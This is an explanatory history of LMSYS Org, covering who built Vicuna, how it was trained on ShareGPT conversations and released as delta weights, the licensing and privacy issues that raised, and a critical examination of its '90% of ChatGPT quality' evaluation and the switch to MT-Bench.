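# The origins of LMSYS Org: Vicuna, FastChat and the path to Chatbot Arena

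## Who founded LMSYS and why

LMSYS Org, the Large Model Systems Organization, began in March 2023 as a group of researchers, mostly doctoral students, centred on the University of California, Berkeley. Within about two months it had released Vicuna, a chatbot; FastChat, the software for training, serving and evaluating Vicuna; and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer.

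LMSYS is best known for the Arena, where it had collected over 800,000 votes on more than 90 language models by March 2024 (LMSYS, 2024). Later that year, the hosts of the technology podcast Latent Space introduced the Arena as the de facto standard for comparing such models, in an episode titled *In the Arena*. The group formed only weeks before the Arena, to build a chatbot.

### ChatGPT, LLaMA and Alpaca

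OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anyone could use it through a website, but nobody outside the company could inspect it, retrain it or run a copy. When LMSYS introduced its own chatbot in the blog post *Vicuna* on 30 March 2023, it complained that the details of ChatGPT's training and architecture remained unclear and that this held back research.

A language model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model predicts the next piece of text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it. A model has open weights when its maker publishes them for others to download. Open weights alone don't make a model fully open source, since the maker may still keep the training data private and restrict use through a licence.

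Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with roughly 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. Researchers could apply for the weights, which Meta granted case by case under a licence that ruled out commercial use. On 3 March somebody posted the files as a torrent. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept spreading.

LLaMA was a base model, meaning that Meta had trained it only to continue text. Such a model contains a great deal of information but does not reliably answer questions. It may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley professor and one of Vicuna's advisers, said in SuperDataScience's *Vicuña, Gorilla, Chatbot Arena and Socially Beneficial LLMs, with Prof. Joey Gonzalez* (2023) that LLaMA "doesn't really speak, doesn't chat".

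The remedy is fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the finished model a little further on a much smaller set of examples of the wanted behaviour, in this case requests paired with good answers. This extra training costs little because the weights already encode grammar, facts and some reasoning, so the model mostly has to learn how to respond.

Researchers at Stanford made Alpaca by having one of OpenAI's models write 52,000 examples and fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on them. In its Vicuna post, LMSYS put the cost at $500 for the data and $100 for the training. Meta had used 82,000 hours of GPU time to train the base model. The Stanford team also published its training script, so any lab with the LLaMA weights, a few hundred dollars and a better set of examples could try to improve on Alpaca. Students at Berkeley thought they knew where to find better examples.

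### The twelve people behind Vicuna

The Vicuna post credits nine "students" and three advisers, and lists five institutions without matching them to people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the research paper that followed, gives affiliations for all twelve. The last column below shows who had already worked on Alpa or SkyPilot, two pieces of software for running large computing jobs.

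| Name | Role | Institution in 2023 | Earlier project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei-Lin Chiang | Student | UC Berkeley | SkyPilot |
| Zhuohan Li | Student | UC Berkeley | Alpa |
| Zi Lin | Student | UC San Diego | Neither |
| Ying Sheng | Student | Stanford | Neither |
| Zhanghao Wu | Student | UC Berkeley | SkyPilot |
| Hao Zhang | "Student" (a postdoc) | UC Berkeley, UC San Diego | Alpa |
| Lianmin Zheng | Student | UC Berkeley | Alpa |
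| Siyuan Zhuang | Student | UC Berkeley | SkyPilot |
| Yonghao Zhuang | Student | Carnegie Mellon | Alpa |
| Joseph E. Gonzalez | Adviser | UC Berkeley | Alpa |
| Ion Stoica | Adviser | UC Berkeley | Both |
| Eric P. Xing | Adviser | Carnegie Mellon, MBZUAI | Alpa |

MBZUAI is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, in Abu Dhabi. Eight of the twelve worked at Berkeley, and many of the links to other institutions came through Hao Zhang. Though supposedly a student, Zhang had finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon under Xing in 2020, according to Zhang's curriculum vitae, then spent three years as a postdoctoral researcher with Stoica at Berkeley and became an assistant professor at UC San Diego in July 2023. Yonghao Zhuang had been Zhang's intern in 2021 before starting a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, according to Zhang's UC San Diego page. The connection with MBZUAI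 also helped with hardware. In the Vicuna post, the group thanked MBZUAI's Qirong Ho, who had given a tutorial with Zhang and Xing in 2021, for help with the computers that served the model.

They also had an older tie through Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where Zheng and Sheng took their first degrees in the same honours class, Zhang took a master's, and Yonghao Zhuang was based while working on Alpa. So the "multi-university collaboration" looks much more like a group of friends, former interns and former supervisors than an agreement between universities.

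### Sky computing, Alpa and a slow demo

Most of the Berkeley members belonged to the Sky Computing Lab, which Stoica led and Gonzalez helped direct. It opened in 2022 as the latest in a series of five-year labs. According to the investment firm Lightspeed, a donor to the lab, its predecessors AMPLab and RISELab produced companies including Databricks and Anyscale. These labs study how to spread computing work over many machines, keep it running when some of them fail, and reduce its cost. They also traditionally give their software away.

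The lab took its name from a proposal by Chasins, Cheung and colleagues (2022) in *The Sky Above The Clouds*, whose authors include Stoica and Gonzalez. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each rent out computers through their own interfaces, which makes it hard for a customer to leave. *The Sky Above The Clouds* proposes a broker between customers and clouds. A user would describe a job, its constraints and what to minimise, such as price or time. The broker would choose a cloud for each part of the job from a catalogue of services, move the data, start the machines and restart whatever failed. In the main example, a machine-learning project, the broker anonymises confidential data on Microsoft's cloud, trains the model on Google's and serves it to users from Amazon's. The authors expected this to be two to three times cheaper and faster than running the project on a single cloud.

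SkyPilot was the lab's working version of that broker. Wu, Chiang, Siyuan Zhuang and Stoica all co-wrote the paper describing it, *SkyPilot* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2023). When the lab launched the software in late 2022, BigDATAwire (2022) reported an example from its developer Zongheng Yang, in which Google charged 8% more than Microsoft for the same Nvidia A100 chip, and Amazon 20% more. Much larger savings come from spot instances, which are spare machines that a cloud company rents out cheaply but can take back at any moment. SkyPilot looks for such machines and resumes the job elsewhere after an interruption. The group later used it this way to cut the cost of training the larger Vicuna from about $1,000 to $300.

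Alpa dealt with another obstacle, that a large model does not fit on one GPU. *Alpa* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to divide the work. Engineers can split a single operation, such as a large matrix multiplication, across several GPUs, which keeps every GPU busy but requires them to exchange results constantly. Or they can cut the model into consecutive stages and give each stage to a different set of GPUs, which needs far less communication but leaves some GPUs idle at times. The best systems of the time combined both methods, and specialists had to work out the combination by hand for each model and cluster.

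Alpa automates the search at two levels. An outer procedure tries different ways of cutting the model into stages and the cluster into groups of GPUs. For each pairing of a stage with a group, an inner procedure finds the fastest way to split the individual operations and returns its estimated running time. The outer procedure then picks the set of pairings with the shortest running time. This tends to keep the heavy traffic among GPUs with fast connections. In tests on a cluster of up to 64 GPUs, Alpa matched a specialised, hand-tuned system on GPT-style models. On four machines, it ran another kind of large model 9.7 times as fast as a different hand-tuned system did.

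Seven of Vicuna's twelve authors had written the Alpa paper together fourteen months earlier. Ten of the twelve, everyone except Lin and Sheng, had worked on Alpa or SkyPilot, so the Vicuna team came largely from two existing systems teams.

Some of them also had an embarrassing experience with a public demonstration of a large model that members of the lab set up in 2022. "It was ridiculously slow", Zhuohan Li recalled in *Building the Future*, a profile by Balkansky and Reeder for Sequoia, an investment firm that funds Li's work. Balkansky and Reeder place the demonstration in the summer, but Li's colleague Kwon, in *PagedAttention & vLLM for Efficient LLM Inference*, dates it to the autumn. Kwon identifies the model as OPT-175B, whose 175 billion weights made it almost three times the size of the largest LLaMA. Even with a model of 13 billion weights, one A100 could handle less than one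 request per second, by Kwon's figures.

Li and Kwon concluded that the problem was how the software managed memory. Their fix became vLLM, a program for serving language models that came out in June 2023. Kwon, Li and their colleagues announced it in *vLLM*, and seven of those nine people had also made Vicuna. The group therefore knew that although fine-tuning a chatbot had become cheap, letting the public use one was still expensive, which Alpaca's example had not shown.

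### Why systems researchers made a chatbot

In August 2023, Gonzalez told SuperDataScience that it was fun to present Vicuna as a battle with Stanford, but that the project was really a chance to try out the lab's tools for cloud computing, distributed training and serving. The students who had built those tools led the project, Gonzalez said. Software for running large models is useful only with a large model that people want to use, and after ChatGPT a chatbot was the obvious choice.

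Zhang presented the work in much the same way. The abstract of a 2023 talk at Imperial College London treats Vicuna and the Arena largely as the engineering problem of serving many chatbots quickly on a limited number of GPUs that universities had donated. Zhang also saw cheaper computing as part of widening access to models. A biography on NVIDIA's website, which misspells the name as Hao Zheng, gives the purpose of Zhang's work on Alpa and Sky as "democratizing large models like GPT-3".

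Chiang remembers a less planned start. According to Quinn's *In The Arena*, a profile published by an investor in the later Arena company, ChatGPT appeared in the third year of Chiang's doctorate on computing systems and raised the question of what research would still be relevant. Chiang called Vicuna a "weekend project" and said, laughing, that the students wanted to prove Berkeley better than Stanford. The rivalry was friendly. Gonzalez's former doctoral adviser, Carlos Guestrin, had led Alpaca, and the Vicuna post thanks two members of the Alpaca team for their advice.

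These recollections are broadly consistent, though Chiang's date from years when the Arena was already famous and its founders had an incentive to tell investors a good story. Gonzalez spoke five months after the event, and the original post supports the account. LMSYS reported in the post that it had used SkyPilot to train and serve the model, and promised to build more of the group's own research into the serving system.

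The accounts differ more on how long the work took. Gonzalez remembered a hack of a few days over a university break, whereas Quinn gives about four months. The Vicuna post came only five weeks after LLaMA was announced, so nobody can have spent four months fine-tuning LLaMA. However, Vicuna was released exactly four months after ChatGPT. Quinn was probably including a winter of reading and experiments, and Gonzalez only the final days of work.

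### An organisation without a legal form

Gonzalez told SuperDataScience that the team created LMSYS while launching Vicuna because it wanted an "umbrella" for the research. Some of the students belonged to the Sky Computing Lab, many also belonged to Berkeley's general AI research group, and several collaborators were at other universities. Publishing under any one lab's name would have left somebody out. According to Balkansky and Reeder, the group quickly bought the domain lmsys.org to host a blog post and a demo.

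At its launch, LMSYS had little more than a domain, a Gmail address, a Discord server, a Twitter account and a page on the code-sharing site GitHub, where it still gives its full name as Large Model Systems Organization. It did not become a legal entity until September 2024. The launch announcement was signed "The Vicuna Team" and used the name LMSYS mainly as a contact address.

Nobody registered LMSYS as an organization, so nobody had to list its founders, and descriptions of them vary. Lifeboat Foundation's *Chatbot Arena*, a notice from June 2023, credits only students and faculty from UC Berkeley. Other early descriptions add UC San Diego and Carnegie Mellon as partners. The LMSYS website now traces the group's origin to Berkeley, Stanford, UC San Diego, Carnegie Mellon and MBZUAI, and the post of 30 March 2023 already named all five. The Berkeley-only description reflects where the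 work was centred, while the list of five covers all the authors' affiliations, including Stanford, which was Sheng's alone.

It is less clear which individuals founded LMSYS. Zhang's curriculum vitae of August 2023 lists "Cofounder. LMSYS Org." Zheng also claims to be a cofounder in a biography for the Linux Foundation, and Wu's AMD profile describes Wu as a co-creator. Siyuan Zhuang mentions only an affiliation. Anastasios Angelopoulos, a statistician who later helped to lead the Arena, told Latent Space that LMSYS started "like a student club" and that Zheng and Sheng created it, but this account is second-hand because Angelopoulos joined a couple of months after the Arena project began. The evidence is strongest for Zheng, who is credited in others' recollections as well as in Zheng's own biography, and who was one of two people, with Zhang, named for correspondence in the Vicuna post.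 The list of twelve names on that post is the closest thing to a founding document.

Zhang was already calling LMSYS a "non-profit" on the UC San Diego page in the spring of 2024, some months before the organization was incorporated.

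## How Vicuna was trained and released

The Berkeley students took Vicuna's training examples from conversations that people had held with ChatGPT and posted on a website called ShareGPT. These examples were free, whereas Stanford had paid OpenAI for the ones it used to train Alpaca.

### The ShareGPT conversations

ShareGPT was a browser extension and website for sharing conversations. When a user clicked a button, the extension copied the whole conversation to a web page with its own link. LMSYS collected about 70,000 of these conversations through the site's public API, which let programs request data.

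ShareGPT supplied the text as HTML, the code browsers use to display web pages. ChatGPT writes in markdown, a simpler notation that uses asterisks for bold type and hash signs for headings. The team converted the HTML back to markdown, the format a chatbot has to produce, and removed some inappropriate or low-quality conversations.

LMSYS then cut long conversations into segments short enough for the model to process at once. By June 2023 it had a larger collection of 125,000 cleaned conversations, which Zheng and colleagues split into 257,000 segments, about two per conversation. Some of the answers Vicuna was trained on therefore referred to earlier parts of the conversation that were not in the same segment.

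### Learning only from the answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training it gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss, which training reduces, measures how badly it predicted the token that actually came next. For Vicuna, the team counted the loss only on the chatbot's side of each conversation:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all the text before it)

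The sum covers the N tokens that ChatGPT wrote. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one given 0.1 adds 2.3.

Vicuna read each conversation as one continuous text, but only its predictions of ChatGPT's replies counted in training. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Peru and ChatGPT answers "Lima". The user then asks how many people live there, and ChatGPT answers "About ten million". The model learns to predict "Lima" from the first question and "About ten million" from all three earlier messages. It needs the user's questions as context, for instance to work out what "there" means, but it isn't trained to write questions of its own. Alpaca's examples each had one request and one answer, so the students had to extend Stanford's script to handle longer exchanges.

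Most of the text counted. The June dataset averaged 2.9 turns per segment and 373 tokens per answer, so answers made up roughly 278 million of its 370 million tokens.

On 12 April, less than two weeks after launch, LMSYS replaced the original model with version 1.1 and listed a fix to the loss computation among the changes. The original format separated the speakers with three hash signs, which also begin a heading in markdown. Version 1.1 used a special end-of-text token instead, which made it easier for software to detect when the model had finished its answer.

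### Longer conversations in limited memory

Alpaca's training script cut off each example at 512 tokens, which is enough for a request and a short answer but not for a conversation. LMSYS raised the limit to 2,048. Training then needed much more memory, partly because of attention, the step in which the model compares each token with those before it. Standard attention code stores these comparisons in a table with a row and a column for every token, so a text four times as long needs a table 16 times as large.

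The team used two existing techniques to save memory. FlashAttention calculates the table of attention scores in small blocks and never stores the full table, yet gives the same result. Gradient checkpointing reduces the memory used for other intermediate results. The computer normally keeps everything it calculates on the way forward through the model's layers, because it uses those results when it goes back through the layers to work out how to change each weight. With checkpointing, it keeps only some of the results and recalculates the rest when needed, so training takes more computation but less memory.

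The larger Vicuna did not fit on one GPU. LMSYS's *FastChat* training instructions recommend eight A100s with 80 GB of memory each, and the team used a standard tool to divide the model among them. The other settings stayed close to Alpaca's. The model went through the data three times in batches of 128 segments, which comes to about 6,000 training steps for the June dataset.

### What the $300 bought

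LMSYS trained the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna on eight A100 GPUs in one day, or 192 GPU-hours. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that Meta had used 135,168 A100 GPU-hours to train the base model. LMSYS therefore did about 0.14% of the total computing used to train the chatbot.

Renting spot machines through SkyPilot cut the cost of training the larger model from about $1,000 to $300, and that of the 7-billion-parameter model from $500 to $140. For the larger model, this works out at about $1.56 per GPU-hour instead of $5.20. At those rates, training the underlying LLaMA-13B alone would have cost between $210,000 and $700,000. These figures are rough, because the training time of "one day" is surely rounded, but the $300 was only a small fraction of the full cost of producing the chatbot.

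The $300 also covers only the final training run. It leaves out failed attempts, the students' time and the data, which cost LMSYS nothing because ChatGPT's users had already generated it. The fairer comparison is with the $100 that Stanford spent on training Alpaca, a smaller model with much shorter training examples. Comparing $300 with Alpaca's total cost is misleading.

### "40x larger"

In the launch post, LMSYS blamed its higher training costs partly on a "40x larger dataset". This looks like a mistake, because 70,000 conversations are only a third more than Alpaca's 52,000 examples. The number makes sense if LMSYS was counting tokens. Zheng and colleagues compared Alpaca's data with the larger ShareGPT collection of June 2023:

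| | Alpaca | ShareGPT, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 52,000 | 257,000 |
| Average turns per example | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Average tokens per answer | 65 | 373 |
| Total tokens | 4.4 million | 370 million |

The June collection was 84 times the size of Alpaca's and, according to LMSYS's list of versions, twice the size of the one behind the earlier Vicuna models. That puts the earlier collection at half of 370 million, or 185 million, which is 42 times Alpaca's total. LMSYS never explained the figure, but it very probably came from this earlier collection.

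Vicuna may not have needed so much data. Zheng and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on only 3,000 segments, about as many tokens as Alpaca was trained on. They took conversations in which GPT-4 had written at least three turns, sorted them into 3,000 groups of similar ones and kept the most typical of each. GPT-4 rated the resulting model 5.95 out of 10, against 6.00 for the model trained on everything. But the full dataset raised the score on a multiple-choice knowledge test from 37% to 47%.

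### Publishing the difference from LLaMA

LMSYS released the code for training, serving and evaluating Vicuna under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use it, including commercially. The weights were harder to release because they were modified from LLaMA's and still covered by Meta's licence.

LMSYS got around this by publishing "delta weights", the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's. If a weight is 0.52 in LLaMA and 0.49 in Vicuna, the delta is −0.03, and someone who has LLaMA can add −0.03 to 0.52 to get Vicuna's 0.49. The deltas are useless without LLaMA, so LMSYS warned on the model's Hugging Face page that they could not be used directly. Users had to run a script that did this addition for all 13 billion weights. It needed about 60 GB of RAM, or less than 16 GB with a slower option.

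The deltas probably kept LMSYS within the terms of Meta's licence, but they did little to control who could run Vicuna, because the script worked with leaked copies of LLaMA as well as approved ones. By 7 April a Hugging Face user called anon8231489123 had posted a compressed version of the 13-billion-parameter model, so people could skip the conversion. LMSYS stopped using deltas in June and published complete weights, still for non-commercial use.

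LMSYS did not publish the conversations. In its launch post, it said it had "no plan" to do so, and in the FastChat instructions that spring it mentioned only "some concerns". A later version of the instructions read, "We will not release the ShareGPT dataset." LMSYS instead provided a file of dummy questions for testing the training code. Outsiders could therefore inspect the method but not repeat the training on the same data. The European Open Source AI Index (2025) notes that Vicuna also has no datasheet, the document in which developers describe what a dataset contains.

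Although LMSYS did not distribute the conversations itself, similar data was easy to find. By 12 April the same anonymous user had posted a collection named "ShareGPT_Vicuna_unfiltered". Somebody else uploaded 52,000 conversations and later expanded the set to about 90,000, all scraped before ShareGPT shut down its API, according to the *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K* on Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's terms

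The "concerns" could have been about OpenAI, the people in the conversations, or both. OpenAI (2023) had updated its terms of use on 14 March, two weeks before Vicuna came out. The terms gave users whatever rights OpenAI had in ChatGPT's answers if they followed the rules. One rule was that they could not "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Another banned scraping OpenAI's own services, but LMSYS had scraped ShareGPT.

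Training on ChatGPT data was already in the news. On 29 March, the day before Vicuna's launch, Google denied having used such data to train its chatbot Bard, after a report that a prominent researcher had resigned over the issue.

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that such rules are enforceable. They argue that a chatbot's answers are largely not subject to copyright, so a company has to rely on its contract with the user. That contract doesn't bind a stranger who trains a model on answers the user posted online. They think bans on competing models are especially weak because such bans may also conflict with antitrust law and other public policy. By late 2024, AI companies had suspended accounts over their terms, but none had sought damages or a court order.

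However, at least some LMSYS members had presumably accepted OpenAI's terms themselves, because the group used GPT-4 to write its test questions and grade the answers, and OpenAI's moderation service to screen messages to the demo. Their better defence was that a free research model did not really compete with OpenAI. LMSYS seems to have seen the problem, since it made the demo subject to OpenAI's terms, LLaMA's licence and ShareGPT's privacy practices, and asked readers to report any potential violation.

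### The people in the conversations

The privacy question is harder to dismiss. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023), a study of the public copies, held that by using ShareGPT, people had "willingly consented" to the collection of their conversations. Zhiping Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, were less sure that users expected the public to see their conversations. They ran an automatic detector over 50,496 ShareGPT conversations from December 2022 to March 2023, and it flagged personal information in about 30,000. That figure may overstate the harm, since a name in a conversation is not necessarily private. But the researchers also read 200 conversations, chosen to include many of the more sensitive ones, and found that people had revealed details about others as well as themselves.

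Those other people had not clicked anything, and even the users who did may only have wanted to send a link to a friend, without agreeing to help train a chatbot. OpenAI later faced a similar misunderstanding over its own sharing feature. Morris (2025) reported in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* that the company withdrew an option in August 2025 that let search engines find shared chats. According to Search Engine Land, users had to tick a box to turn it on, but OpenAI concluded that too many could still share things by accident.

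LMSYS described filtering out inappropriate and low-quality conversations but did not mention removing names or other personal details. Withholding the dataset stopped people from reading LMSYS's copy of the conversations, but Vicuna might still have memorised parts of them and might repeat them. Later projects were more careful. *WildChat* (Zhao et al., 2024) showed users a consent form before recording anything and then anonymised the data. *ShareChat* (2025) again relied on links that users had shared, but removed personal information before publishing the conversations.

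### Later versions

Version 1.3, released on 22 June 2023, used the doubled dataset and added a 33-billion-parameter model, which LMSYS introduced in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*. Version 1.5, the last in LMSYS's list, followed on 1 August. It came in 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter sizes and used the same amount of conversation data, but started from Llama 2, Meta's new base model. Meta had used 368,640 GPU-hours to train the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, according to *Llama 2* (2023), nearly three times as many as for its predecessor.

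The new base model doubled the length of text that Vicuna could handle to about 4,000 tokens. LMSYS also offered versions that could handle 16,000, which it made by dividing each token's position number by four, so that position 8,000 became position 2,000.

Vicuna 1.5 came under the same licence as Llama 2, which allowed most companies to use the model commercially. This removed Meta's earlier restriction on commercial use, but it also made Vicuna harder to describe as purely a research project, and the training data still came from ChatGPT. Meta had also added a rule, much like OpenAI's, that nobody could use Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model, except one derived from Llama 2.

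## The claim of 90% of ChatGPT's quality

LMSYS announced Vicuna as a chatbot with "90%* ChatGPT Quality". In a note attached to the asterisk, LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and said that more rigorous work was needed. To get the figure, LMSYS had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, write the questions and mark the answers in place of human raters. Researchers now call this kind of marking LLM-as-a-judge.

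### How LMSYS arrived at 92%

The team chose eight categories of question, including roleplay, coding and maths, and Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of an unknown quantity. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and the team selected ten per category, 80 in all. The team then collected answers from Vicuna, ChatGPT, Google's Bard, Alpaca and the original LLaMA.

For each question, LMSYS put Vicuna's answer and one other model's answer into a single prompt. It asked GPT-4 to score both from 1 to 10, based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and then explain the scores. LMSYS added up each model's 80 scores to get a total out of 800.

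| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total as a share of the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The 90% figure comes from the last row, where Vicuna's total of 638 is 92% of ChatGPT's 693. Per question, Vicuna averaged 8.0 and ChatGPT 8.7. LMSYS also reported that GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions, so ChatGPT won outright on 44 of the 80, which few people would guess from "90% of the quality".

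The arithmetic is correct, but whether it supports the claim of 90% of ChatGPT's quality depends on the questions, the judge, the use of a ratio, and how much a good-looking answer shows about the model that wrote it.

### Questions that nobody had asked

In a comparison of evaluation methods that May, LMSYS listed the source of Vicuna's questions as "GPT-4 generated", so they did not come from real users. Each exchange stopped after one reply, although LMSYS had trained Vicuna to hold longer conversations. Only ten questions covered coding and maths, where LMSYS admitted that Vicuna was weak. By the summer LMSYS had archived the test and advised people not to use it, partly because the questions were "relatively easy" (*vicuna-blog-eval*, 2023).

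LMSYS used GPT-4 to write new test questions because the leading chatbots answered older ones, including those Stanford had used for Alpaca, so well that people struggled to tell the answers apart. Published questions might also have been in the models' training data. GPT-4 could write new questions cheaply, and the team adjusted its instructions to GPT-4 until the questions were difficult for weaker models.

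But Vicuna's ranking against ChatGPT depended on the questions. *QLoRA* (Dettmers et al., 2023), a paper on fine-tuning with less memory, compared several chatbots on Vicuna's 80 questions and on 953 requests that people had written for the OpenAssistant project. It reported the results as Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. On Vicuna's questions, Vicuna rated 8 points above ChatGPT with GPT-4 as the judge and 68 points above it with human raters. On the OpenAssistant requests, again with GPT-4 as the judge, ChatGPT rated 79 points above Vicuna, which corresponds to winning about 61% of comparisons. Changing the questions was therefore enough to reverse the order, even with the same judge. The 92% is a result about those 80 questions and a poor guide to chatbot use in general.

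### The order of the answers

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li et al., 2023) gave GPT-4 the same 80 questions with LMSYS's prompt, but ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna to ChatGPT on 51.3% of the questions when Vicuna's answer came first, but on only 23.8% when it came second. Its verdict changed on 37 of the 80 questions. Although the prompt told GPT-4 to ignore the order, it showed position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt.

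The bias mattered much less when one answer was clearly better. Vicuna beat Alpaca on 92.5% of the questions whether its answer came first or second, and only four verdicts changed. Overall, most changed verdicts involved pairs that GPT-4 scored within a point of each other, as one would expect for two chatbots supposedly as close as Vicuna and ChatGPT.

So it matters which answer LMSYS put first. On its results page, *Vicuna Evaluation Examples*, the opponent is "Assistant #1" and Vicuna is "Assistant #2". The code behind the page also treats the second score in each pair as Vicuna's, and according to *Evaluations* (2023), a guide to the test's data files, that score belongs to the second answer in the prompt. Vicuna almost certainly came second throughout, in the position that GPT-4 tends to mark down. Position bias therefore made Vicuna look worse, and correcting for it would probably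 raise the figure above 92%. In Wang's data, averaging the two orders gives Vicuna outright wins on 37.5% of the questions instead of 23.8%.

LMSYS had also asked GPT-4 to score both answers, a format later found to favour whichever came first. Zheng and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt on pairs of very similar answers, both written by GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. GPT-4 favoured the first answer in 30% of cases when asked which was better, and in 46% when asked for two scores, the highest rate of the four versions.

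Even with the order effect removed, GPT-4 might not judge answers as people do. Three members of Wang's team independently compared Vicuna's and ChatGPT's answers to all 80 questions, without a fixed order, and took the majority opinion as correct. GPT-4 with the original prompt matched that majority 52.7% of the time, whereas random guessing among win, tie and loss would match it about 33% of the time. The individual annotators matched it 71.7% of the time on average, but that figure is inflated because each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority.

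Wang and colleagues improved the judge fairly easily. A language model writes in sequence, so a score given first cannot draw on the explanation that follows. Asking for the explanation first raised agreement to 56.5%. Averaging three such attempts for each order of the two answers raised it to 62.5%, and having people decide the most doubtful fifth of the cases brought it to 73.8%, about the level of a single annotator.

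Human judgement is not an exact standard either, since the annotators often disagreed with one another. *QLoRA* concluded that GPT-4 was a cheap and reasonable alternative to human raters, but that existing chatbot benchmarks were "not trustworthy". Both conclusions seem right for Vicuna. GPT-4 could reliably distinguish Vicuna from Alpaca, but the gap of 0.7 points out of ten between Vicuna and ChatGPT was too small for it to measure well.

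### What the percentage measures

GPT-4 evidently marked each answer partly by comparison with the one beside it, so dividing one total by another wrongly treats its marks as absolute amounts of quality. Vicuna scored 638 against ChatGPT and 704 against Alpaca, presumably with the same 80 answers. That 66-point difference is larger than the 55 points that separated Vicuna from ChatGPT.

The marks also bunched towards the top of the scale. LLaMA scored 513, or 74% of ChatGPT's 693, although it was a base model that often failed to answer the question. The two never appeared in the same prompt, so this percentage is only indicative. Still, hardly anyone who had used both would have said that LLaMA had three-quarters of ChatGPT's quality. Vicuna scored 125 points more than LLaMA, which is about 69% of the 180-point gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT.

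In LMSYS's defence, Vicuna and ChatGPT were scored head to head, so their totals are comparable, and the group published all the figures needed for these calculations. LMSYS could fairly have said that Vicuna got 92% of ChatGPT's marks, but the headline presented that score as a measure of quality.

### Style and knowledge

A more fundamental criticism came from another group at Berkeley, which included three people thanked in the Vicuna post. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) asked whether a weaker model trained on ChatGPT's answers learns ChatGPT's abilities or mainly its style.

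"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" tested models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, mostly from ShareGPT. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. By this measure, that model imitated ChatGPT even better than Vicuna did.

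The researchers then tested the models on academic knowledge, factual questions and programming, using questions with known answers. Training on more ChatGPT data improved the scores little and sometimes lowered them. On factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before this training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. Training on questions of the same type raised LLaMA's score to 27, so imitation could teach a narrow skill but did not transfer ChatGPT's general knowledge.

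The imitation models learned to write like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also used one 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% of the time after the most training. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. In one example, the imitation model explained a machine-learning method in a confident, well-organised answer that was completely wrong. Crowd workers without the relevant expertise could easily miss such errors, and Gudibande and colleagues found the same trends in GPT-4's ratings. This is a serious problem for Vicuna's evaluation, because a judge who rewards detail and good structure will give high marks to a model that has learned to produce them.

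However, they had not tested Vicuna. They trained their own models on a somewhat different mixture of data, and made one pass through it, while LMSYS made three passes through its data. Their finding that knowledge did not improve also conflicts with LMSYS's results. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, fine-tuning raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 47.0% to 52.1% and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 35.2% to 47.1%. The smaller model improved more when trained on whole conversations than on only the first exchange of each.

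So imitation could do more than change a model's style, but the larger Vicuna still scored well below GPT-3.5's 70.0%. Gudibande's group was probably too pessimistic about fine-tuning, but right that it could not make up for a weaker base model.

### MT-Bench

LMSYS responded to the doubts about its test by replacing it with MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in June 2023. MT-Bench also has 80 questions in eight categories, but people wrote them and each has a follow-up. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. MT-Bench has more questions on hard tasks than the old test, with ten each for maths, coding, reasoning and extracting information from a text.

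For the main scores, GPT-4 graded one model's answers at a time and gave its explanation before the score. Grading each model separately removed position bias, since there was no second answer, and a model's score no longer depended on its opponent. The table compares these scores with results on MMLU.

| Model | MT-Bench, out of 10 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 2.61 | 47.0% |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.53 | 48.1% |
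| Vicuna-13B | 6.39 | 52.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.94 | 70.0% |
| GPT-4 | 8.99 | 86.4% |

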